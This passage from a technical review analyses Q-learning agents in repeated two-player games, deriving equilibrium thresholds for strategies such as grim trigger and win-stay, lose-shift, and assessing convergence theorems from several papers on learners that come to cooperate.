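This describes a table that further updates would leave unchanged, so the learning rate does not appear. With four states and two actions, there are eight equations in eight unknowns. The maximum makes them awkward to solve directly, so Usui and Ueda assume that the candidate strategy's actions are the learner's best ones, solve the equations, and then check the assumption. The candidate passes if its action has the larger Q-value in all four states, including states that two players using it would never reach.

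For example, here are the Q-values against win-stay, lose-shift when R = 40 and δ = 0.9, with the payoffs that produce them:

| State | Opponent's next action | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | C | 40 forever: **400** | 50, 25, then 40 forever: 396.5 |
| CD | D | 12, 25, then 40 forever: 358.5 | 25, then 40 forever: **385** |
| DC | D | 12, 25, then 40 forever: 358.5 | 25, then 40 forever: **385** |
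| DD | C | 40 forever: **400** | 50, 25, then 40 forever: 396.5 |

The larger values (in bold) are for cooperating after CC and DD and defecting after CD and DC. These are the choices win-stay, lose-shift makes, so the strategy passes the test.

Equilibria of this kind are equivalent to subgame-perfect equilibria here, once the players have a rule for the first round. Subgame perfection requires each strategy to be a best reply after every possible history. Every history ends in one of the four states, and a memory-one opponent responds only to that state, so a strategy that is a best reply in all four states is a best reply after every history. Usui and Ueda had expected these equilibria to be weaker than subgame-perfect ones.

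### Why thirteen of the sixteen strategies fail

Usui and Ueda checked all 16 memory-one strategies one at a time and proved that only always defect, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift form an equilibrium with a copy of themselves over a range of discount factors. A shorter argument gives the same list and shows more clearly why the other strategies are excluded.

When learners remember only one round, the next state depends only on the round they are about to play. A learner's current state therefore matters only because it determines the opponent's next action. If the opponent takes the same action in two states, the learner's Q-values are the same in both, so the learner can't strictly prefer to cooperate in one and defect in the other.

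This rules out tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat opponent copies the learner's last action, so it cooperates after both CC and CD. To play tit-for-tat itself, the learner would have to cooperate after CC and defect after CD, even though its Q-values are identical in the two states. It could do this only if cooperating and defecting had equal Q-values, and Usui and Ueda show that such a tie requires both T + S = R + P and δ = (T − R)/(R − S). In the running example T + S is 62 and R + P is 57, 65 or 73, so the first condition is never met.

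The underlying problem is that tit-for-tat's punishments echo. After a lone defection, two copies take turns defecting and average 31 per round, when either could restore mutual cooperation by declining to retaliate. Usui and Ueda also work out the best reply to tit-for-tat. With the running payoffs it is:

| R | Always defect | In between | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | δ below 0.52 | Alternate between C and D | δ above 0.90 |
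| 40 | δ below 0.40 | Repeat one's own last action | δ above 0.46 |
| 48 | δ below 0.08 | Repeat one's own last action | δ above 0.36 |

So a patient learner that faces tit-for-tat learns to cooperate unconditionally, which gives the opponent a reason to start defecting.

The same argument eliminates the eight of the 16 strategies that act differently after CD than after DC. One player's CD is the other's DC, so two copies of such a strategy take opposite actions in those states. For this to be an equilibrium, defection would have to be the best reply to cooperation, and cooperation the best reply to defection. But after CC both copies are in the same state and take the same action, which is a contradiction.

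Two copies of any of the remaining eight strategies take the same action as each other in every state. If such a strategy cooperates in some state, cooperating there earns R and leads to CC, while defecting earns T and leads to DC. Since T is larger than R, cooperation is better only if the players do sufficiently better after CC than after DC. Three strategies fail because they prescribe the same action after CC as after DC, so defecting doesn't reduce later payoffs: always cooperate, win-shift lose-shift, and the strategy that defects only after DD. Two others defect after CC and cooperate after a lone defection, which rewards defecting. That leaves grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift, and always defect, which never cooperates and so doesn't need to deter defection.

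This explains the earlier example in which a player gained by always defecting against win-shift, lose-shift, a strategy that simulated learners often end up with. A player who defects after DD gets T instead of R. Both players then defect in the next round, as they would have done anyway. The deviation gains T − R and loses nothing later, so win-shift, lose-shift is not an equilibrium at any δ.

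Usui and Ueda left open whether two different strategies can form an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma they can't, if we exclude ties. If one player always takes the same action, the other's best reply is always defect, and the best reply to that is also always defect, so both players use the same strategy. Otherwise, each player's best action depends only on the other's next action, so the two must either match in every state or take opposite actions in every state. If they match, much the same argument as above leads back to grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift. If they take opposite actions, one of them gets S in every round, and that player will accept this only if it gets to exploit the other in the next round. The players would therefore have to alternate. To deter a player from defecting out of turn, the resulting round of mutual defection would have to be followed by one in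 which that player cooperates alone. This can't deter both players, because only one of them can cooperate alone after mutual defection.

### Thresholds without exploration

Always defect is an equilibrium at every δ, because cooperating against it lowers a player's payoff in that round by P − S, which is 13 points here, and does not change what the opponent does next.

For grim trigger, the state that matters is CC. Cooperating earns R forever, and defecting earns T once and P forever after:

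R/(1 − δ) > T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives **δ > (T − R)/(T − P)**. In the other three states the opponent defects whatever the learner does, so defecting earns P − S more than cooperating.

For win-stay, lose-shift, a defection after CC leads to one round of mutual defection and then back to cooperation. Cooperating and defecting give the same payoffs from the third round on, so we only need to compare two rounds:

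R + δR > T + δP

This gives **δ > (T − R)/(R − P)**. The comparison after DD is the same, because the opponent cooperates there too. After CD and DC, defecting is always better because it earns more immediately and restores cooperation a round sooner.

| Strategy | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Every δ | Every δ | Every δ |
| Grim trigger | δ above 0.72 | δ above 0.40 | δ above 0.08 |
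| Win-stay, lose-shift | Never (2.57) | δ above 0.67 | δ above 0.09 |

At R = 32, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 18 points, then loses at most 7 in the single round of mutual defection that follows. Win-stay, lose-shift therefore cannot deter defection at any discount factor. It can be an equilibrium only if 2R > T + P, which here means R > 37.5.

The thresholds show where cooperation overtakes defection, but the size of the advantage also matters because a learner has to detect it in noisy estimates. For grim trigger, the advantage of cooperating after CC is (δ(T − P) − (T − R))/(1 − δ). At R = 40, this is 125 points at δ = 0.9 and 1,475 at δ = 0.99. For win-stay, lose-shift, the advantage is δ(R − P) − (T − R), which rises only from 3.5 to 4.85 points and can never exceed 5. Over the same change in δ, the Q-values grow from 400 to 4,000. A very patient learner therefore has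 more reason to use win-stay, lose-shift than a moderately patient one, but it has to estimate its Q-values to within about 0.1% to detect the advantage.

### How exploration moves the thresholds

If the opponent keeps exploring, it departs from its strategy with probability ε/2 in each round, and the learner's Q-values average over these departures. The Q-values do not account for the learner's own future exploration, because the update always uses the highest value in the next state's row.

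Geng and colleagues prove that a strategy that strictly passes the test without exploration still passes if exploration is rare enough. They also derive exact conditions for the donation game with cost c and benefit b. Always defect remains an equilibrium at every exploration rate. Win-stay, lose-shift requires

δ > c / [(1 − ε)(b(1 − ε) − c)]

and grim trigger requires

2c / [b(1 − ε)(2 − ε)] < δ < 2c / [(1 − ε)(bε + 2c)]

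Both also need ε < 1 − c/b. Tit-for-tat fails with exploration too, because cooperating has the same advantage in all four states, so a learner would either always cooperate or always defect.

The same calculation for the running example gives these ranges of δ:

| ε | Grim trigger, R = 40 | Win-stay, lose-shift, R = 40 | Grim trigger, R = 48 | Win-stay, lose-shift, R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
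| 0 | Above 0.40 | Above 0.67 | Above 0.08 | Above 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.41 to 0.9993 | Above 0.69 | 0.08 to 0.996 | Above 0.09 |
| 0.1 | Above 0.47 | Above 0.91 | 0.12 to 0.971 | Above 0.14 |

The lower limits rise because accidents make the opponent's cooperation less dependable, so a player has less to lose by defecting. The effect is large where cooperating had only a small advantage to begin with. At R = 40 and δ = 0.9, win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium without exploration, but not when the opponent explores in 10% of rounds. Above ε = 0.126, it isn't an equilibrium at any δ.

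The upper limit for grim trigger is more surprising, because it means that a player can be too patient for the strategy to be an equilibrium. The limit comes from the states in which grim trigger punishes. Suppose R = 40 and both players are defecting. If one of them switches to cooperating, it gives up about 13 points a round while it waits for the opponent to cooperate by accident. This happens with probability ε/2 each round, so the wait lasts 2/ε rounds on average. The state then becomes CC, and both players go back to cooperating. Their cooperation also lasts about 2/ε rounds, until the opponent's next accident, and is worth 15 points a round more than mutual defection. A player who cares enough about the distant future will accept losing 13 points a round during the wait to gain 15 a round for about as long afterwards, so it stops punishing.

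At ε = 0.01 each phase lasts about 200 rounds, so only a player with δ above 0.9993 finds this worthwhile. More exploration shortens the wait and lowers this limit on δ, but it also makes restored cooperation less valuable. At R = 40 and ε = 0.1, it is no longer worthwhile at any δ. At R = 48, restored cooperation yields 23 points a round more than mutual defection, and the problem appears at lower values of δ, although the limit never falls below about 0.96. At R = 32 the gain is only 7 points, and grim trigger has no upper limit on δ.

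For any fixed δ below 1, grim trigger becomes an equilibrium again once exploration is rare enough, because the wait is then longer than the player's horizon. In practice, δ and ε can easily fall in the range where grim trigger is not an equilibrium. Geng and colleagues simulated learners with b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.999, and reduced ε from 1 to 0.01. At that final ε, grim trigger is an equilibrium only for δ between 0.20 and 0.985, while win-stay, lose-shift needs only δ above 0.26. Their learners started with always defect and moved to win-stay, lose-shift.

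### Stag hunt and hawk-dove

The test works for any game with two players and two actions. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. Matching the other player is best, so R > T and P > S, and both prefer the stag, so R > P. In hawk-dove, two players compete for a resource and a fight is the worst outcome for both. The payoffs are ordered T > R > S > P, so each player prefers to defect against a cooperator and to cooperate against a defector.

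Meylahn and Janssen (2022), in *Limiting Dynamics for Q-Learning with Memory One*, used computer algebra to find all the equilibrium pairs of memory-one strategies in these two games and the prisoner's dilemma. Only one pair is possible in all three games, and it consists of two players using win-stay, lose-shift. We can see why by solving the Bellman equations for five strategies, each against a copy of itself and without exploration:

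| Strategy | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Hawk-dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Never | Every δ | Never |
| Always defect | Every δ | Every δ | Never |
| Grim trigger | δ > (T − R)/(T − P) | Every δ | Never |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | δ > (T − R)/(R − P) | Every δ | δ > (T − R)/(R − P) and δ > (S − P)/(R − P) |
| Win-shift, lose-shift | Never | Every δ | Never |

Of the three candidates left by the prisoner's dilemma, hawk-dove rules out always defect and grim trigger, because both require a player to meet defection with defection even when cooperating would earn more immediately and have no later downside. Win-stay, lose-shift also requires defecting at an immediate loss, but the resulting round of mutual defection restores cooperation, which can make up for the loss. Swapping the two lowest payoffs of the running example, so that S = 25 and P = 12, turns the game into hawk-dove.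 With R = 40, win-stay, lose-shift then needs δ above 0.46 to be an equilibrium. This threshold comes from the need to make punishment worthwhile, rather than from the need to deter defection as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Hawk-dove also has equilibria in which the two players use different strategies. For example, at any δ, one player can always defect while the other always cooperates. In the stag hunt, even win-shift, lose-shift is an equilibrium, so two accurate learners could alternate between stag and hare indefinitely.

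### Two rounds of memory

*Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Ueda, 2021) derives a condition that every equilibrium strategy must meet, instead of testing all 65,536 memory-two strategies. The condition extends the argument that ruled out tit-for-tat. If two histories end with the same round and the opponent is about to take the same action after both, the learner's best action is also the same. When both players use the same strategy, this restricts the actions that strategy can take in different states, and only 2,048 strategies satisfy the restrictions. Many of these need not be equilibria.

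Ueda gives three examples that are:

- **Delayed grim trigger** cooperates only if both players cooperated two rounds ago.
- **Delayed win-stay, lose-shift** cooperates only if both players took the same action two rounds ago.
- **All-or-none** cooperates only if the players took the same action as each other in both of the last two rounds.

The delayed strategies ignore the most recent round, which effectively splits the match into two separate games, one in the odd rounds and one in the even rounds. The response to a defection comes two rounds later, so δ² replaces δ in the conditions, and each threshold is the square root of the original.

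All-or-none punishes a defection with two rounds of mutual defection. This deters a defection if (R − P)(δ + δ²) > T − R. Ueda's theorem lists another condition, (R − P)(δ + δ²) > P − S, which appears to be a sign error. His own Q-values imply that punishing is better than cooperating when (R − P)(δ + δ²) + (P − S) > 0, and in a prisoner's dilemma that is always true. Without the extra condition, the thresholds are:

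| Strategy | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed grim trigger | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Delayed win-stay, lose-shift | Never | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| All-or-none | Never | 0.46 | 0.08 |

At R = 40, players who can remember two rounds therefore have a forgiving equilibrium, all-or-none, once δ reaches 0.46, whereas win-stay, lose-shift requires 0.67. All-or-none's threshold is close to grim trigger's 0.40, but it still returns to cooperation after two rounds of punishment.

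Ueda proves that if the opponent's strategy uses only the last k rounds, a learner that remembers more gains nothing from the extra rounds. The oldest round in the learner's state doesn't affect the opponent's next action and drops out of the next state, so the correct Q-values don't depend on it. The same reasoning then applies to the next-oldest round, and so on until only k rounds are left. Equilibria for learners with shorter memories therefore remain equilibria for learners with any longer memory. These include grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift, always defect and Ueda's three examples.

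A larger table still makes learning harder. A memory-two learner facing grim trigger must estimate 32 entries instead of eight. The correct values repeat across rows, but the learner starts without this information and has to estimate each entry separately.

### Where learning can stop, and where it goes

At R = 40 and δ = 0.9, all six of these strategies are equilibria if there is no exploration. Always defect is an equilibrium at every δ, so raising δ past a threshold makes lasting cooperation possible without making defection less stable. We cannot determine from the Bellman equations which equilibrium learners will reach, or whether they will reach one, since players who keep switching to best replies can cycle instead.

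The test also assumes accurate Q-values, which the learning process may not produce. Usui and Ueda ran a Q-learner against a fixed grim trigger opponent with T = 6, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, for which grim trigger needs δ above 0.4. At δ = 0.2 the learner should have learned to always defect, but it learned grim trigger. Its first defection ended the opponent's cooperation for good, so it could update its estimate for defecting after CC only once. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a table that started at zero, that update raised the estimate to 1.2, while the correct value was 6.25. When Usui and Ueda made the opponent err in 1% of rounds, the players sometimes returned to CC, and the learner found that always defecting was better.

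## Convergence proofs for learners with memory

Two theorems describe how ordinary Q-learners with memory behave while both players are still learning. One shows that learners whose Q-tables start close enough to an equilibrium's tend to keep playing that equilibrium's strategies. The other describes how two copies of the same learner move from always defect to win-stay, lose-shift.

### Learners that start near an equilibrium

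Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2024) prove the more general theorem in *Reinforcement Learning, Collusion, and the Folk Theorem*, another version of *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*. It covers any number of players with separate tables, whose states record a fixed number of past rounds. Take a strict subgame-perfect equilibrium, so that each player has a single best action in every state, and let Q* be the table of correct values when everyone plays it. The theorem assumes that:

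- every entry in every learner's table starts close to Q*;
- the nth update of an entry uses a learning rate of λ/n, where λ is a small constant;
- each player experiments in round t with probability λ/t, a rule that the appendix specifies.

For any failure probability η > 0, if λ is small enough, then with probability at least 1 − η the learners' greedy strategies match the equilibrium in every round.

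The proof depends on ξ, the smallest gap in Q-value between the best and second-best action in any state. In the running example with R = 40 and δ = 0.9, ξ is 13 for always defect and grim trigger but only 3.5 for win-stay, lose-shift. The Q-values start within ξ/4 of their correct values. As long as they stay within ξ/2, the best action in each state keeps the highest Q-value, so no learner changes its strategy.

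Suppose all entries are still within ξ/2 of their correct values and the opponents play their equilibrium actions. The new evidence is then the correct payoff plus δ times an estimate that is off by at most ξ/2. Its error is at most δξ/2, so the update can't move an entry more than ξ/2 away from its correct value. Only an opponent's experiment can do that, because it produces a payoff and a next state that don't belong to the equilibrium.

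The shrinking learning rate limits the damage. If the learner has visited a state many times without disturbance, those visits have pulled the entry toward its correct value, and one misleading update has little weight compared with all of them together. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues show that L visits are enough, counting the disturbed one, if

L ≥ 2M / (ξ(1 − δ))

where M is a bound on the size of the Q-values. For win-stay, lose-shift with M = 500, L is 2,858 at δ = 0.9. At δ = 0.99 it is about 206,000, because a single wrong estimate can be ten times as large and each correct update pulls the entry back only a tenth as strongly.

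We still need to show that experiments rarely come too close together. The probability of an experiment falls as λ/t, so the expected number of times that two occur within L visits to the same state is finite, even over an infinite future. Lowering λ makes this number as small as we like. If the exploration rate stayed constant, two experiments would eventually come close together with certainty, and this argument would fail.

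The conditions in the appendix require a very small λ, below about 0.000002 for win-stay, lose-shift at δ = 0.9 and a 5% chance of failure. The proof bounds one sum much more loosely than necessary, and tightening that bound raises the limit to about 0.0007. But even at 0.0007, a billion updates would move an entry only 1.5% of the way to a fixed target, and a learner would average 0.015 experiments in a billion rounds. So over any realistic period, these learners keep their strategies mainly because they hardly learn. These are worst-case bounds, so much faster learners may be stable too, but the theorem doesn't prove that.

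### From one equilibrium to a folk theorem

To prove a folk theorem for learners, Askenazi-Golan and colleagues need a suitable equilibrium for almost every payoff combination that the ordinary folk theorem allows. They start from a 2016 theorem by Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, which shows that patient players can get as close as they like to any such combination with strategies that use a finite number of past rounds. These equilibria need not be strict, so Askenazi-Golan and colleagues lengthen each punishment by one round to ensure that every deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff. In a two-player game, this can require up to seven more rounds of memory. Seven more rounds multiply the number of states in the prisoner's dilemma by 4^7 = 16,384.

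The resulting set of outcomes is large. At R = 40, one player could cooperate in every round while the other defects in every second round. They would average 26 and 45 per round, so the exploited player would still get more than the 25 from mutual defection. If the players are patient enough, there is a table near which two learners would sustain approximately these payoffs. There are other tables near which they would always cooperate or always defect, so the theorem gives no reason to expect cooperation in particular.

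Punishments in this folk theorem have to be deterministic, because randomising requires equal Q-values, which would make the gap ξ zero. But randomising can sometimes hold an opponent to a lower payoff than any fixed action can. In matching pennies, a player who always shows the same side loses every round to an opponent who knows it. For the theorem to cover an outcome of this game, both players would have to get more than they do from winning every round. This is impossible, so the theorem covers no outcomes here, which fits with the endless cycling of stateless learners in the same game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the restriction makes no difference because defecting is already the harshest punishment.

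A related problem can arise when a player who is being punished has two equally good replies, because the equilibrium then isn't strict in that state. In a footnote, Askenazi-Golan and colleagues consider this harmless because any other reply still gives the player a lower payoff. But their proof for Q-learning requires a positive gap in every state, so it doesn't cover this case as written.

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues note that the theorem holds for any finite set of states, not only lists of recent rounds. For example, a single state meaning "someone has defected before" would let a learner play the textbook grim trigger, which a learner that remembers only a fixed number of rounds cannot play.

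The choice of states can also create stable outcomes that aren't equilibria for players with better memories. In an example with T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, both players use win-stay, lose-shift, but after mutual cooperation each occasionally gets a false private signal that the other defected. A player who gets this signal immediately after the first round should ignore it, because the opponent's strategy begins with cooperation. In later rounds, the same signal may reflect a real punishment. A player who remembers only one round can't tell the two cases apart and does best to defect in both. The strategy pair therefore attracts the gradient-based learners that the paper also studies, although a player with full memory would sometimes deviate from it.

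### Stable strategies with unstable payoffs

The theorem also guarantees that the learners' expected discounted payoffs, summed from the first round onward, will be close to those of the equilibrium. This is because, with high probability, nobody experiments in the first L rounds, and later rounds add almost nothing to the discounted sum. The guarantee does not cover what the learners earn per round in the long run.

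Suppose two learners start with Q-tables near that of grim trigger and cooperate. Each experiments in round t with probability λ/t. These probabilities add up to infinity, so one learner will eventually defect as an experiment. After that, only simultaneous experiments can restore cooperation. These have probability λ²/t² in round t, which adds up to a finite number, so they happen only finitely often. With probability close to 1, both learners keep grim trigger as their greedy strategy forever, yet their payoffs fall from 40 per round to 25 and stay there, even though the discounted sum from the first round is still close to 400.

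Two learners using win-stay, lose-shift recover quickly, so their average payoff does approach 40. (With λ as small as the proof requires, the first experiment would take far longer than any real market will last. The difference would matter for learners who explore more.)

### Why the result is local

The learners in this theorem already play the equilibrium in the first round, and the proof shows only that they keep playing it. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues therefore go beyond what they have proved when they write in their conclusion that standard algorithms are "prone to discover" these equilibria.

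For win-stay, lose-shift at R = 40 and δ = 0.9, the theorem applies only if each of a learner's eight entries starts within 0.875 of its correct value. If the entries were drawn independently at random from the range of possible values, 120 to 500, the chance of this would be about 2 in 10^19 for each learner. The true basin of attraction must be much larger than the neighbourhood in the proof, but Askenazi-Golan and colleagues leave its size and the speed of convergence to future work. Kasberger and colleagues start every entry at about 60, so the theorem doesn't apply to their simulations.

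### From defection to cooperation in self-play

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, prove that learners can change strategy and end up at a cooperative equilibrium. The paper studies self-play, in which both players act from one shared Q-table with memory-one states. After each round, the algorithm updates the table using the first player's experience and a constant learning rate.

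Their example uses the same payoffs as Banchio and Mantegazza's stateless game: T = 2 + g, R = 2g, P = 2 and S = g. With g = 1.8 these are 3.8, 3.6, 2 and 1.8. The discount factor is 0.6.

The paper prints two different conditions on δ. The proposition about win-stay, lose-shift requires δ > (T − R)/(R − P), which matches the threshold derived earlier and equals 0.125 here. The text after it assumes δ > (T − P)/(R − P), which equals 1.125 here. The second condition is evidently a misprint, because T is larger than R in every prisoner's dilemma, which puts the expression above 1, where no discount factor could satisfy it.

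Without exploration, the theorem assumes that both players have just defected, that the table favours defection in all four states, and that a few entries start in the right ranges:

| Condition on the starting table | In the example | What it ensures |
|---|---|---|
| Q(DD, C) > P/(1 − δ) | Above 5 | The learner stops always defecting |
| Q(DD, C) < (P + δR)/(1 − δ²) | Below 6.5 | Used with the next two conditions |
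| Q(CC, C) > (P + δR)/(1 − δ²) | Above 6.5 | The learner eventually cooperates after CC |
| Q(CC, C) > Q(DD, D) | | It keeps cooperating after DD in the meantime |
| Q(CC, C) < R/(1 − δ) | Below 9 | It then keeps cooperating after CC |

Here 5 is the value of permanent mutual defection, 9 is the value of permanent cooperation, and 6.5 is the value of defecting after CC if the players go on alternating between DD and CC.

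The next table shows how one set of starting values that meets these conditions changes during learning, with α = 0.1. In the CD and DC rows, which the players never reach, the entry for defecting is 6.4 and the entry for cooperating is 6.

| After round | Q(DD, C) | Q(DD, D) | Q(CC, C) | Q(CC, D) | Greedy strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.00 | 6.40 | 7.00 | 7.50 | Always defect |
| 9 | 6.00 | 5.97 | 7.00 | 7.50 | Win-shift, lose-shift |
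| 13 | 6.39 | 5.97 | 7.00 | 7.17 | Win-shift, lose-shift |
| 17 | 6.67 | 5.97 | 7.00 | 6.94 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| 19 | 6.78 | 5.97 | 7.08 | 6.94 | Win-stay, lose-shift |

At first the players defect in every round, so only Q(DD, D) changes. It falls toward 5 and drops below Q(DD, C) in round 9. From then on, the players cooperate after DD. They still defect after CC, so they alternate between the two states.

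This alternation updates two entries in turn. Cooperating after DD earns 3.6 and leads to CC, so Q(DD, C) rises. Defecting after CC earns only 2, and Q(CC, D) falls toward 6.5. Before reaching 6.5, it drops below Q(CC, C), which hasn't changed because the players have not yet cooperated after CC. Once they do, they receive 3.6 in every round and Q(CC, C) climbs toward 9. No other entry changes again, so the players keep this strategy permanently.

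Only the strategy and a single table entry converge, and the final table is far from accurate. For example, the learner's estimate of the value of cooperating after DD against win-stay, lose-shift remains 6.78, while the correct value is 9.

The starting values that Bertrand and colleagues call optimistic are high only relative to the value of mutual defection. Q(CC, C) must start below the value of permanent cooperation. The common practice of starting every entry above any value the game could yield violates this condition. Kasberger and colleagues' starting values are too low, since at δ = 0.9 they are about 60 and mutual defection is worth 250.

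In a conference presentation, Bertrand and colleagues show that the learners stayed with always defect when none of the conditions held. When only the condition that Q(DD, C) exceeds 5 held, the learners went back and forth between always defect and win-shift, lose-shift.

Still, the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. When a designer can't set the Q-values directly, as with the neural networks that the paper also tests, Bertrand and colleagues suggest training first with completely random play. In the example, this gives every state the same row, with 7.05 for cooperating and 7.25 for defecting. The theorem requires Q(DD, C) and Q(CC, C) to lie on opposite sides of 6.5, but here they are equal. Even so, if we apply the update rule to this table with α = 0.1 and no exploration, the learners reach win-stay, lose-shift after nine rounds.

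A higher δ widens the range in which Q(DD, C) has to start, but it also slows learning. If we multiply Q-values by 1 − δ to put them on the scale of a single round, the range runs from P to (P + δR)/(1 + δ), so it is empty at δ = 0 and grows with δ. The gap between Q(DD, D) and its limit shrinks by only a fraction α(1 − δ) per round, so raising δ from 0.6 to 0.99 makes the first stage about 40 times as long if the starting table is the same on the single-round scale.

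### Adding exploration

A further theorem covers players that explore at a constant rate. In this paper ε is the probability of taking the non-greedy action, which corresponds to 2ε in the convention used above. If ε and α are small enough and the starting conditions hold, the learners reach a cooperative strategy with high probability within a number of rounds proportional to 1/α.

The proof compares the learners with ones that never explore. A single update can move an entry by at most α(T − S)/(1 − δ). In the example this is 0.5 at α = 0.1, enough to close the starting gap between the two CC entries, and 0.005 at α = 0.001. A lower learning rate makes each experiment less disruptive, but it also slows the process and leaves time for more experiments, so ε has to be small as well. If experiments occur in few enough rounds, the entries cross in the same order as they would without exploration.

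Bertrand and colleagues show that at least one player experiments in more than k of T rounds with probability at most 2^T × (2ε)^(k+1). This bound is crude: with T = 100 and k = 10, it is below 1 only if ε is below about 0.0009. The actual probability at ε = 0.01 is less than 1 in 100,000, so the theorem's method probably works with much more exploration than the bound allows.

The theorem has two other limitations. Its conclusion is that the learners reach win-stay, lose-shift *or* win-shift, lose-shift, although the discussion around it mentions only the former. The difference matters because win-shift, lose-shift is not an equilibrium. The theorem also concerns reaching a strategy, not keeping it, and learners with a constant α and ε may still move away later. (The theorem describes the constant in its limit on α as independent of δ, the payoffs and the starting table, but the proof builds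 this constant from quantities that depend on all three.)

Bertrand and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds for each of several combinations of α and ε. Cooperation was more likely when both were low, and the learners never cooperated at ε = 0.2. The paper's explanation for the failure at ε = 0.2 is that win-stay, lose-shift is no longer an equilibrium, but by its own formulas for the Q-values, the strategy remains one up to ε of about 0.255 when g = 1.8 and δ = 0.6. A more likely reason is that frequent exploration corrects the optimistic estimates, or disturbs the order in which Q-values cross, before cooperation is established.

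### How much the shared table matters

Bertrand and colleagues name self-play as the main limitation of their analysis. Without exploration, self-play removes the dilemma. Both players start in DD and read the same row of the same table, so they always choose the same action, and the payoffs from one-sided defection, T and S, never occur. The learner is in effect choosing whether both players get R or both get P, and R is higher.

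The threat of punishment plays no part in how these learners come to cooperate, because T and S appear in neither the starting conditions nor the updates. The proof would work just as well if T were 1,000, when nothing could deter a defection. In the running example with R = 32, win-stay, lose-shift is not an equilibrium at any discount factor. Yet at δ = 0.9, two players who share a table would still learn it if Q(DD, C) started between 250 and about 283, Q(CC, C) started between about 283 and 320, and the other conditions held. The threat matters only once exploration lets the learners discover what a lone defection earns.

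Separate tables with identical entries would behave the same way, because without exploration they would receive identical updates. A small difference is enough to break the pattern. Suppose Alice has the starting table from the worked example, and Bob's table is the same except that his Q(DD, D) is 6.6 instead of 6.4. Alice starts cooperating after DD in round 10, when Bob still prefers to defect. She receives 1.8, and her estimate for cooperating falls from 6.00 to 5.96, just below her estimate for defecting. Bob receives 3.8, and his estimate for defecting rises from 6.11 to 6.26. Alice goes back to defecting, and Bob is further from cooperating than before.

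The two learners may still cooperate later, but they now have to start at about the same time, whereas with a shared table any change in one learner's policy automatically changes the other's.

In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) provide evidence that separate learners can overcome this problem. They simulated 1,000 pairs of learners with separate tables and random starting values, using T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0, S = −0.2, δ = 0.98, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. By the end, the learners cooperated almost all the time. They used Expected SARSA, which values the next state by the average over the learner's possible actions, including exploratory ones, whereas Q-learning uses the maximum. At ε = 0.01 the difference is small.

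This took on the order of a million rounds, whereas Bertrand and colleagues' learners needed around a thousand. The payoffs and parameters also differ, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the shared table and the chosen starting values. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the self-play theorem is a poor guide to how quickly independent learners cooperate. The mechanism is probably different too. When Barfuss and Meylahn removed the randomness of individual rounds from learning, at most 40–50% of starting tables led to win-stay, lose-shift. In the noisy version, learners kept moving into that strategy from the other two equilibria, and the self-play proof doesn't describe this movement.

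### What a global theorem would need

| | Askenazi-Golan and colleagues | Bertrand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Any finite repeated game with a suitable equilibrium | Prisoner's dilemma with memory-one |
| Tables | Separate | One shared table |
| Outcome | Any strict equilibrium | Win-stay, lose-shift (with exploration, possibly win-shift, lose-shift) |
| Starting values | All entries near their correct equilibrium values | Always defect, with certain entries in given ranges |
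| Learning rate | Shrinks with each update of an entry | Constant |
| Exploration | Shrinks over time | None, or constant and small |
| Conclusion | Learners keep the strategies they start with | Learners change to a cooperative strategy |

Both theorems apply to learners who begin by always defecting, but they lead to opposite results, so the initial strategies alone do not determine whether the players learn to cooperate. In the example with g = 1.8 and δ = 0.6, the correct value of cooperating against a permanent defector is 4.8. If this and every other entry starts within 0.05 of its correct value, Askenazi-Golan and colleagues' theorem implies that slow enough learners will probably defect forever. If instead Q(DD, C) starts a little above 5 and the other self-play conditions hold, two players with a shared table learn to cooperate.

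Neither theorem shows where independent learners end up from arbitrary starting Q-tables. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, no theorem could show that slow learners always reach cooperation, because always defect is also a strict equilibrium, and learners that start near it can converge to it. A global result would have to give the probability of each outcome, or at least prove that learners settle on some equilibrium.

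Even the weaker goal is difficult for independent Q-learning. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) notes that, without extra information, convergence proofs still cover only the two classes of games that Leslie and Collins studied. Convergence can also fail in practice. Rawat cites experiments by Hu and Wellman in which two learners moved around a grid. In a version with a single equilibrium Q-table, independent Q-learners converged in 20% of trials, while Nash-Q, which uses the other player's payoffs, converged in all of them.

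Convergence guarantees are stronger for learners that hold their strategies fixed while they estimate values. According to *Quantifying the likelihood of collusion by provably convergent reinforcement learning* (2024), a 2017 algorithm of this kind by Arslan and Yüksel provably converges in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory.

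## Best-response graphs: cycles, basins of attraction and merged states

A batch learner holds its strategy fixed while it estimates values, and revises that strategy only at the end of each batch of many rounds. If both players are batch learners and revise at the same time, each faces an opponent whose strategy is fixed throughout the batch, so Watkins and Dayan's theorem applies. With a long enough batch, each learner finds its best reply to the other's current strategy.

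Learning then becomes a walk on a finite graph. Each node is a pair of strategies, and arrows lead to the pairs the players reach by switching to best replies. With memory-one states there are 256 nodes. A Nash equilibrium is a node the players never leave. Meylahn and Janssen show that, in the limit of infinitely long batches, a batch version of Q-learning follows these arrows exactly.

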